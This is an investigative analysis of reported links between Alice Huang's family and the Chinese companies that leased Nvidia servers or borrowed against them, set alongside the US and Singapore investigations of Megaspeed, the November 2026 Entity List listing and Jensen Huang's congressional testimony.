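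Century Litong is an Nvidia preferred cloud partner, but that does not add a link to the family. Lettall says it formed strategic partnerships with Nvidia and server makers as it built up the business, and many companies have such agreements.

### Who guaranteed the leases

Lettall took on the risk that Century Litong might fail to pay its lessors. In its notice on the first guarantee, Lettall described the situation as of 17 May 2024, three days before it acquired the last shares in Century Litong. It promised to cover 407 million yuan, almost the whole amount, on a 38-month lease from Lanman, even though Century Longteng may still have owned 4.9 per cent of Century Litong. Lettall received no counter-guarantee, so it had no security if it had to pay.

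By the last guarantee, in December 2024, the total had reached 1,509.59 million yuan, equal to 92 per cent of Lettall's net assets, and all of it was for Century Litong. Lettall reported the same total in *Notice on the Expected Guarantee Ceiling for Subsidiaries in 2025* (2025) and again in *Notice on Increasing the 2026 Guarantee Ceiling for Subsidiaries* (2026), published in July 2026, so it had apparently guaranteed no further leases in the meantime. This fits with Reuters finding five leases from 2024 and reporting no later ones for Century Litong.

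A default would have cost Lettall's shareholders far more than anyone connected to Century Longteng. The guarantees also help explain how a company founded only in June 2023 could lease so much equipment in 2024. The lessors could rely on a listed manufacturer's credit instead of Century Longteng's or the Huang family's.

### A supervisor in common with a customer and a supplier

Tang reports that when Lettall invested in Century Litong in 2023, the plan was for Century Longteng, or a third party acceptable to both, to provide data-centre hosting and software services. A footnote in Lettall's reply to the stock exchange suggests that some dealings of this kind between Century Litong and companies close to its founder may have continued after Lettall took full ownership.

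The footnote concerns a supervisor whom Century Longteng appointed to Century Litong and who left after Lettall took full ownership. Supervisors monitor a Chinese company's directors and accounts but don't manage the business. According to the footnote, this person had also been a supervisor of Shanghai Jitie, which rented data-centre space to Century Litong, and of Century Litong's largest customer in 2024, which Lettall identifies only as Company Three.

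Company Three used many of the leased servers. Lettall names it as the user in the Lanman, Suyin and Jiangnan leases, the first two of which probably cover the two batches of 128 servers that Reuters describes. Company Three builds and operates data centres, so it may have rented the computing power to others. It signed its contract in June 2024, after Lettall had taken full ownership. An unnamed information-services company used the servers in the three later leases.

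If Company Three belonged to the same group as Century Longteng, a company with past links to Huang Yu and Kang could have been using the servers after their links to Century Litong had ended. The footnote is not enough to establish this, because supervisors often serve several companies, and Lettall does not say who appointed this one to Company Three or whether the appointments overlapped. Lettall's independent directors said that Century Litong had no related-party relationship with its main customers and suppliers, apart from one subsidiary, and that no single party controlled both sides of its trade.

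Lettall gives Company Three's registration date (18 July 2022) and registered capital (740 million yuan). Those details should be enough to identify the company in China's public company register, which would also list its shareholders.

### Century Longteng and its owners

Kang's role at Shanghai Century Longteng is better documented than his shareholding. Reuters cites a 2022 government announcement that identified him as the company's executive director. Under Chinese company law, this title usually means a sole director who serves in place of a board, although the English could also translate a more ordinary management post. Either way, he held a senior position the year before Century Longteng founded Century Litong. The announcement cannot show whether he was still at the company in June 2023, or in April 2024 when the first server lease was signed.

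Huang Yu's connection to the Shanghai company is less specific. Reuters reports that an investment company "linked to" her and Kang held shares, which could mean that they owned, managed or had invested in the investment company. The size of the holding and the date it ended would show how much the link matters. Century Huatong already had a majority of Century Longteng in June 2023, so the investment company's shares alone could not have given it control.

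Century Huatong is a listed company that earned about 78 per cent of its 2022 revenue from online games. Tencent owns about 10 per cent of it. Century Huatong has invested alongside Huang Yu and Kang, but that does not make it a family business.

The investors may have known each other for much longer. In a newsletter, *Alice Huang's Rise*, Zhou (2026) writes that in 2010 Kang founded a Shanghai investment firm called Hexi, where Alice Huang began her career. Zhou also places Century Huatong and 7Road in a series of deals involving many of the same investors and partnerships. If this is right, Alice Huang and Kang had a professional connection as well as the reported family one. Zhou's account could be checked against the listed companies' shareholder disclosures. Shared investors in earlier deals are weak evidence about who owned the servers' lessee in 2024.

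### 7Road and Alice Huang's directorship

Century Huatong, a listed company, links Century Litong to Megaspeed. It owns the company that founded Century Litong. It also holds an interest in 7Road Holdings, whose former overseas subsidiary took the name Megaspeed in 2023, according to China Money Network.

That overlap makes it plausible that people at the two businesses knew each other, but it doesn't show that servers or money moved between them. An interest in 7Road would have given Century Huatong an indirect share of Megaspeed only while 7Road still owned it. China Money Network doesn't report how large Century Huatong's interest was or when 7Road stopped owning Megaspeed.

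Only one of the reported corporate links involves Alice Huang personally. Century Huatong owns 70 per cent of a company where she used to be a director. Reuters' reported description, that she "previously served as a director", does not make clear whether she served while Century Huatong was the majority owner. If she did, she probably dealt with its management, since a majority owner normally chooses most of the board. If Century Huatong bought the company after she left, she may never have worked with it. In either case, a seat on one subsidiary's board would have given her no authority over another, such as Century Longteng.

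### Huang Yu's control of the Wuhu company

Wuhu Century Longteng shares a name with the Shanghai company, but Huang Yu controlled the Wuhu company through investment vehicles until early 2026, whereas Century Huatong held a majority of the Shanghai company by June 2023. The shared name and Kang's senior posts at both suggest that the two companies began as parts of one project, but they do not show that Century Huatong owned any of the Wuhu company or that Huang Yu controlled the Shanghai one.

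Huang Yu's control through investment vehicles does not show how much of the company's profit was hers. Chinese investors often use limited partnerships, in which the general partner makes the decisions even if others put up nearly all the money. She could have controlled Wuhu Century Longteng whether her own investment was small or large.

Kang chaired the company until 2024, according to The Straits Times, and someone else has since taken over. He had therefore left the post at least 15 months before the company pledged 252 modules to Ping An Bank in April 2026.

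Huang Yu's control ended much closer to the time of the loan. China Money Network says only that it ended in "early 2026" and doesn't name the new controlling owner. The loan could have come anywhere from a few days to about four months later. A bank normally takes weeks to assess a $70 million loan, so the company may have applied while she was still in control. It may also have bought the modules by then.

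The company's entry in the public register should give the date the change of shareholders took effect or was recorded. The new owner's identity matters as much, because a sale to an unrelated buyer would end her influence more clearly than a transfer to an associate. Comparing the date with the loan application and the purchase contract for the modules would show which decisions came before the sale.

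The H100 and H200 servers that the Times traced to the Wuhu company may have been recorded while Huang Yu reportedly controlled it, because many of the filings the Times read date from before December 2025. If so, the family connection was current at the time of filing, which the evidence does not establish for the April 2026 loan.

### Who owned each borrower when it raised the money

The table applies the ownership dates to each transaction, assuming that Reuters' five leases are the five that Lettall guaranteed.

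| Financing | Date | Owner of the borrower | Reported family link at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanman lease | Signed April 2024 | Lettall, at least 90 per cent; Century Longteng, the rest | Possibly a small indirect stake through Century Longteng |
| Suyin, Jiangnan, Chongqing Xinyu and Bangyin leases | Signed June to December 2024 | Lettall, 100 per cent | None through ownership |
| Ping An Bank loan | April 2026 | Not stated | Huang Yu's control had reportedly ended in early 2026, and Kang's time as chair in 2024 |

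Lettall may have owned all of Century Litong even by the time the Lanman lease was registered. The first lease Reuters reported dates from May 2024, and Lettall was the sole owner by the last third of that month. If Lanman registered its claim earlier in May, Century Longteng still held up to 4.9 per cent of Century Litong, but for less than three weeks after the registration.

Century Litong is therefore "linked to Alice Huang's family" mainly through its origins. Its founder was a company in which a family-linked investor held shares, and that company sold its entire stake before Century Litong signed four of the five leases. This link does not support a claim that the family owned the servers or decided to lease them. Century Litong may have ordered some of the servers before it signed the leases, since its first purchase contract with its main server supplier dates from February 2024,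 but Lettall had held at least 90 per cent of Century Litong since the previous summer.

The reported connection is stronger for Wuhu Century Longteng. Alice Huang's sister reportedly controlled the company until shortly before the loan, and the man Reuters calls her husband had chaired it. It is reasonable to call this a recent family connection, but the reported facts don't establish that the family controlled the company on the date of the pledge.

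### Whether Alice Huang owned, ran or profited from the businesses

Alice Huang's known position was at Megaspeed in Singapore, which is not a party to any of the six transactions. Neither the news reports nor Lettall's disclosures identify her as a shareholder, director or manager of Century Litong, either Century Longteng company or any of the lessors. They also report no payment to her from the leases or the loan.

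This is limited evidence that she had no financial interest, because company registers list legal owners and may not show someone who benefits through a private agreement. The obvious place to look is the partnership agreements of the investment vehicles in the Wuhu company's ownership structure. These would show who put in the money and who was entitled to the returns, but they are not normally public.

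The difference between Reuters and the Times over Kang is relevant because, under Article 1062 of China's Civil Code, a married couple generally own jointly what either earns from business or investment during the marriage, unless they agree otherwise. If Kang earned money from these companies while he and Alice Huang were married, she might have a legal claim to part of it. But she is a Hong Kong resident, so mainland rules may not apply to the couple's property, and neither news organisation reports what Kang earned. Such a claim would not mean she took part in any decision about the servers.

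Another possible connection is a business relationship between Lettall and Megaspeed. Lettall has a Singapore subsidiary that rents computing power from a supplier with servers in Malaysia and rents it on to customers, and Megaspeed also works in that market. At the end of 2024, Lettall had about 822 million yuan in advance payments outstanding with the supplier, which it calls Company Seven. Lettall's reply does not connect Company Seven with Megaspeed, and many other companies run data centres in Malaysia. Any such connection would also concern servers in Malaysia, not the ones that Century Litong leased in Shanghai.

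## The US investigation of Megaspeed and how the listings relate to it

No published evidence connects Lettall's business in Malaysia with Megaspeed, so evidence linking Megaspeed to the servers in China would have to come from elsewhere. The United States and Singapore have both examined Megaspeed and might well find a link, because they can demand records that reporters cannot. Neither government mentioned Century Litong or Wuhu Century Longteng in its main public statement on the case.

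### What the two governments investigated

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described the US investigation of Megaspeed in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 for "potential export control violations", after its monitoring for chip diversion found suspicious activity. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, agents of the Bureau of Industry and Security also visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

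According to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, police and customs officers began their own investigation of several companies in February 2025, without a request from any foreign government. They suspected false declarations about server purchases. Singapore learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only on 24 June 2025, the day of the visit. Police interviewed Alice Huang that day and took her passport. They returned it on 26 February 2026, when she left the country, and Singapore has barred her from coming back.

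The American departments call the June visit an "enforcement action", while the ministry calls it a voluntary post-shipment verification, a check that goods are where the buyer said they would be. Neither government has published what the agents found. The agents may not have seen many servers, because the companies under investigation had sent theirs on to Malaysia.

Accounts differ on how hard the United States pursued the case after that. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) describes a pause at the request of prosecutors. According to Wu's *US Commerce and Justice Departments in Rare Joint Update on Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), the New York Times and Bloomberg reported that the inquiry stalled after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted investigators in August 2025. The Commerce and Justice Departments said they wanted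 to correct inaccurate reporting, but their statement does not identify the errors or mention Teter or a pause. Civil investigators often stand back once prosecutors take over, so a pause at Commerce would not mean that the government had shelved the case.

Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, although it found insufficient evidence against Alice Huang over the declarations. None of the six has been in Singapore since February 2025. The ministry says Singapore charged four people and four companies between February 2025 and July 2026 with offences including fraud over server purchases. It does not name them, but Megaspeed is presumably not among them because the ministry describes it as still under investigation.

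By early December 2026, no US charges had been reported against Megaspeed, Nvidia or Alice Huang. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* that the Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness. This suggests that the case is active and that prosecutors want Nvidia's evidence, though a witness's status can change. The lack of charges about two years into the investigation is only weak evidence of innocence, because export cases depend on records from several countries.

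### The Entity List decision

On 23 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. The rule took effect the day the bureau filed it, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *US Commerce Department Adds Seven Companies Including Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026). The table lists the seven names as given in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), which quotes the rule.

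| Company | Country in the rule | Reported connection to Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | The company Alice Huang ran |
| Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Not stated |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited | Singapore | None reported; an Alibaba subsidiary, according to Reuters |
| Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd | Malaysia | Subsidiary |
| MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | Malaysia | Not stated |
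| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Shares the name |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Thailand | Shares the name and the alias "7Road International" |

"PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company, so PT Megaspeed International may be Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary with an address in Malaysia. If so, the list now covers the company whose imports are the best public evidence of what Megaspeed bought.

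None of the seven listed entities is a borrower, lessee or lender in the Chinese filings. A listing would make little difference for advanced chips, because a company in China needs a licence for them anyway. It would matter more for other goods. Each of the seven now needs a licence for everything the US export rules cover, including ordinary spare parts, and the bureau will presume that it should refuse.

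The bureau says it listed the seven companies because of a "significant risk" that they are diverting advanced computing goods or will start to. It does not claim that any diversion took place. US rules also allow it to list a company that it reasonably believes has already acted against national security. Officials may have chosen the weaker ground because they had no firm evidence of past diversion, or because a public accusation could complicate the criminal case. A committee drawn from several departments makes these decisions without hearing the companies first, and it needs far less evidence than a court would.

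Political pressure could explain the date of the rule as well as a new discovery could, so the timing does not show how strong the evidence was. ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) notes that the bureau posted the rule hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang. According to Wu, the Financial Times and other outlets had already reported that Commerce was slow to list Megaspeed.

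The listing restricts what Megaspeed can buy from now on. It does not penalize past purchases or make them unlawful.

Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will use all legal avenues to protect its reputation. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the Megaspeed investigations were continuing and that he did not want companies to use Singapore to get around American controls.

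### What Megaspeed and Nvidia say

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American and local laws on shipping advanced technology. It has hired outside lawyers to investigate the press reports about its business, according to Bot Mutiny. Their inquiry would be useful if it listed the serial number and present location of every server Megaspeed bought. A company under criminal investigation has good reason not to publish such a list, but it could give one to the authorities.

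Nvidia has released little about its own checks on Megaspeed. In October 2025, after the New York Times reported the American inquiry, Nvidia said its staff had visited several Megaspeed sites and it had found no reason to believe anyone had diverted its products. By then Megaspeed had been on Nvidia's "no sell" list for about four months. The listing is compatible with the statement, since a cautious supplier might stop selling to a customer as soon as Commerce asked for the records, whatever its own staff had found. Staff on a site visit will notice a missing server only if they compare the serial numbers in the data centre with a complete list of what the customer bought, including machines from other companies.

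On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it had created the post of chief compliance officer, reporting to the chief executive and the board, and was considering outside candidates. It also said that a new vice president would lead a national security team, and that it planned to require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025, and more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs already use it, a small part of the millions the company has sold.

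This requirement could have exposed some of the suspected diversion earlier. If a neocloud in Malaysia had registered a rack with the tool and the rack was then moved to Shanghai, it would have either reported its new location or stopped reporting, and either would have prompted questions. But the requirement as announced applies to cloud providers, while the filings suggest that the servers passed through a chain of dealers. Century Litong rents out computing power, so Nvidia might require it to use the tool in future. It got its 2024 servers from Company Six, however, and other companies had presumably owned them before that. If Century Litong ran the tool, it would show that the servers were in Shanghai, which the filings already state, but not how they got there.

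The US government also changed its rules in November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) imposed a licence requirement on advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent there are exempt if they meet reporting conditions. Had this rule applied in 2024, Megaspeed's imports into South-East Asia would have needed licences, and the Commerce Department would have had applications naming the buyer and the intended use.

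### Jensen Huang's testimony

Jensen Huang answered questions from two congressional committees behind closed doors on 1 December 2026. In his opening statement, he expressed a "firm belief" that Nvidia had not broken US law, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang delivers opening statement at first US congressional hearing* (Combs, 2026). He also said that Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, according to the summary of the statement in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

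That second claim goes well beyond his assurance that Nvidia sold no restricted chips to customers it expected to divert them, because it requires knowing where all of Megaspeed's chips are.

Jensen Huang did not seem to have that knowledge himself. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he did not recall or know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries, what checks Nvidia had made on it or why the sales stopped. He said Teter was responsible for export compliance and for checking customers. The summary comes from the committee's Republican majority and is plainly hostile, but the answers it lists are specific. He may have relied on what his staff told him about Megaspeed, in which case their evidence matters more than his.

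Teter gave his own interview the next day. The committee asked him whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government about Megaspeed as a favour to Alice Huang. He replied that one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). A lawyer declining to rule out a motive is not evidence of it, but his reply does support the press reports that Nvidia approached the government about the case.

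Jensen Huang testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, and senators of both parties asked about smuggling and the sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). His prepared statement was more cautious than Stanciuc's summary of the earlier one. According to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), he said that Nvidia did not knowingly sell advanced chips to companies that diverted them to China, and that he would get to the bottom of the matter.

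One of his answers to the House committees on 1 December relates indirectly to the Chinese filings. He said he does not know Kang Wei, whose past posts connect Alice Huang with both Century Longteng companies. If that is accurate, he had no personal dealings with the person who links her most closely to the two companies. Nvidia's sales staff could still have known Kang, since Century Litong, which Shanghai Century Longteng founded, became an Nvidia preferred cloud partner.

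### The reported intelligence finding

US intelligence officials have determined that Alice Huang gave information to China's Ministry of State Security, according to a New York Times report published in The Straits Times on 2 December. Two weeks earlier, Reuters's sources had said that the agencies were still trying to determine her relationship with the ministry, and that she was probably an asset who shared information, not a trained spy (The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026)). The agencies may have become more confident, or the two news organisations may have spoken to people with different views. Reuters could not verify the espionage allegations, which Beijing rejects. Neither Reuters nor the New York Times could reach Alice Huang.

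Jensen Huang told Congress that he never gave Alice Huang confidential or sensitive information, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026). He also said he did not believe she was a Chinese intelligence operative, The Straits Times reports. According to the House committee's summary, at least once in China she had unmonitored access to his phone and computer, which held non-public business information. These statements could all be true, because she could have seen information that he did not give her. The committee does not claim that she copied anything.

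Even if the intelligence finding is right, it is very weak evidence about the servers. It concerns information, which a person could supply to a ministry without moving any chips. The finding may explain why the US government gave the Megaspeed case more attention than other suspected diversions, but it cannot help identify who sold a server to a company in Shanghai.

### The filing dates and the investigation

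Reuters wrote that businesses linked to Alice Huang's family and associates helped equip China's AI industry while US authorities were investigating Megaspeed. The table shows how well the dates fit that description.

| Date | Financing and equipment in China | Investigation of Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, month not stated | | Commerce opens its investigation |
| May to December 2024 | Century Litong's five leases, up to 512 servers | |
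| February 2025 | | Singapore opens its investigation |
| May 2025 | | Commerce asks Nvidia for sales records |
| June 2025 | | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed; US agents visit |
| After June 2025 | | Justice takes the lead |
| Late 2025 | Gigabyte ships to Malaysia the rack later traced to Shanghai | |
| February 2026 | | Singapore warns Alice Huang and returns her passport |
| April 2026 | Wuhu Century Longteng's loan against 252 modules | |
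| November 2026 | Creditors' filings still visible in the registry | Joint statement; Entity List decision |

The April 2026 loan falls within the US investigation on any reading. Whether the 2024 leases do depends on the month Commerce opened its case. If it opened the case before May, all five leases came afterwards. If it opened the case after September, all the servers had already reached Century Litong, assuming that Reuters' leases are the ones Lettall disclosed. All five leases predate Singapore's inquiry.

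In 2024, Century Litong and its lessors probably did not know that Megaspeed was under investigation. The first step involving an outside party that the two departments describe is the request to Nvidia in May 2025, five months after the last lease, so the leases are very unlikely to have been a reaction to the inquiry. When Ping An Bank lent to Wuhu Century Longteng in April 2026, the case had been in the newspapers for six months. The bank may not have connected the borrower with Megaspeed, or it may have decided that an American inquiry into a Singapore company did not affect a loan in China.

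The dates also bear on Alice Huang's possible role, but differently for each borrower. Most of Century Litong's leases date from before she left Megaspeed, so she could at least have influenced what Megaspeed sold, but her family had no reported ownership link to Century Litong at the time. Her family's connection to Wuhu Century Longteng is closer and more recent, but that company took out its loan about seven months after Megaspeed says she left. It could have had the modules much earlier, and no published source gives their purchase date, which matters more here than the loan date.

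An overlap in time is weak evidence of a connection, because thousands of AI servers were sold in China between 2024 and 2026, and nearly all of those sales would overlap with the Megaspeed investigation.

### Whether any document traces a server to Megaspeed

No published document links Megaspeed to a particular machine in China. The filings that Reuters read do not cover how the machines reached China. Three other pieces of evidence come closer to showing such a link, but none establishes it.

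Shipping records are the most direct evidence of what Megaspeed received. TechSpot reports that Reuters reviewed records compiled by ImportGenius, a trade-data company, and found that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026. Its suppliers included Giga Computing, Gigabyte's server unit.

The imports were probably lawful if Megaspeed had no Chinese parent, and they are consistent with a business that fills data centres in South-East Asia. To show diversion, investigators would need a record of the same machines leaving Indonesia, or proof that they are now somewhere else. If Lettall's list matches Reuters', Century Litong had received all the servers in its leases by September 2024, so only imports from the first eight or nine months of that year could include them. The modules in Wuhu could have come from imports over a much longer period.

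The records show that Nvidia hardware kept reaching Megaspeed's subsidiary into 2026, after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Server makers or distributors may have sold it machines from stock or delivered earlier orders. TechSpot does not say which supplier shipped what in which year, so it is unclear whether Gigabyte's sales came before or after Nvidia's decision. Since hardware kept arriving despite Nvidia's refusal to sell, Megaspeed could have gone on acquiring machines after Alice Huang left.

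Gigabyte traced a rack in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia, the only case in which a manufacturer has traced a machine listed in a Chinese filing to a buyer. Gigabyte will not name that buyer or say whether Megaspeed is a customer. The refusal means little, since companies routinely keep customers' names private.

A Gigabyte statement from 30 November is weak evidence that the buyer was not one of the Malaysian companies on the Entity List. Gigabyte said it would stop supplying the customer if it found a breach of their agreement. By then, supplying a listed company had required a licence for a week, with a presumption of refusal, so Gigabyte would have had to stop whether or not there was a breach. This assumes that its spokesperson was speaking carefully and knew about the new listings, which is far from certain. The buyer could also be an unlisted Megaspeed affiliate.

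Super Micro's sales records could provide the missing evidence of a connection. The ministry says information about Super Micro, as a server supplier, was relevant to the police investigation, and that the company gave limited cooperation. Singapore has asked US authorities for help since July 2025 and says it has received little. Super Micro also made some of the servers that the Times traced to companies tied to Alice Huang's family, though it denies doing business with those companies.

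If Singapore's police had the serial numbers of the Super Micro servers in their case, they could compare them with those in the Chinese filings. A match would connect the two sets of machines for the first time, but it would not prove that Megaspeed sold the server to China, because the police are looking at several companies. If none matched, the Super Micro servers in China probably came through other buyers.

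### How the servers could have reached China

Someone may have imported the servers lawfully before the rules tightened. This explanation fits Century Litong best, because its servers could contain H800s from before October 2023. Lettall says it obtained its computing resources through lawful channels. But someone other than Company Six would have had to import the servers and hold them for months.

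The 252 modules could also have been supplied lawfully. Reuters reports no chip model for them, so they could contain H20s imported before April 2025 or even Chinese-made chips. Licensed H200s are unlikely, because Nvidia had earned nothing from its licences by the spring of 2026. If the modules are among the servers the Times identified at the same company, they contain H100s or H200s. An earlier lawful import can't explain those chips or the Blackwell machines.

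The servers could instead have come from resellers with no connection to Megaspeed. Reuters reported on such a market in China in April 2024, a month before Century Litong's first servers arrived. The Departments of Commerce and Justice say prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations since President Trump returned to office, over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. The alleged scheme involving three men tied to Super Micro would alone be about nine times the size of the $270 million Reuters reported.

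Century Litong's documents give this explanation limited support, since Lettall disclosed that a dealer, Company Six, delivered the servers. But Lettall does not identify Company Six's suppliers, which could include Megaspeed or someone who bought from Megaspeed. The servers could therefore have been bought from a reseller and still have once belonged to Megaspeed.

Megaspeed could also have supplied the companies more directly. It had access to large quantities of Nvidia hardware, some of it from Gigabyte, which made some of the machines found in China. Its former chief executive's sister reportedly controlled one of the borrowers, and Shanghai Shuoyao, which pledged the Gigabyte rack, says it is a Megaspeed service provider. Commerce also found Megaspeed's activity suspicious enough to investigate before any of the Chinese filings became public. These are good reasons to look for a connection,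 since they show that Megaspeed had the means and the contacts, but much the same would be true if its servers had never left South-East Asia.

The evidence against the servers having come through Megaspeed is not strong either. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, Nvidia found no sign of diversion when it visited, and the US government has alleged only a risk. Neither Nvidia nor the government has published the records behind its position, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has accounted for all of Megaspeed's servers.

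The best-documented final step for the 512 servers is purchase from a dealer, and no public evidence favours Megaspeed over other possible earlier sources. The modules in Wuhu are harder to judge because no seller, delivery date or chip is given. The Gigabyte rack is the most promising machine to investigate because only one buyer's name is missing between the manufacturer and the rest of its route.

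US investigators could test the Megaspeed explanation without China's help by comparing sales records with the hundreds of serial numbers The Times has copied from the Chinese registry. In May 2025, they asked Nvidia for its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and American law gives them ways to demand Super Micro's sales records too.
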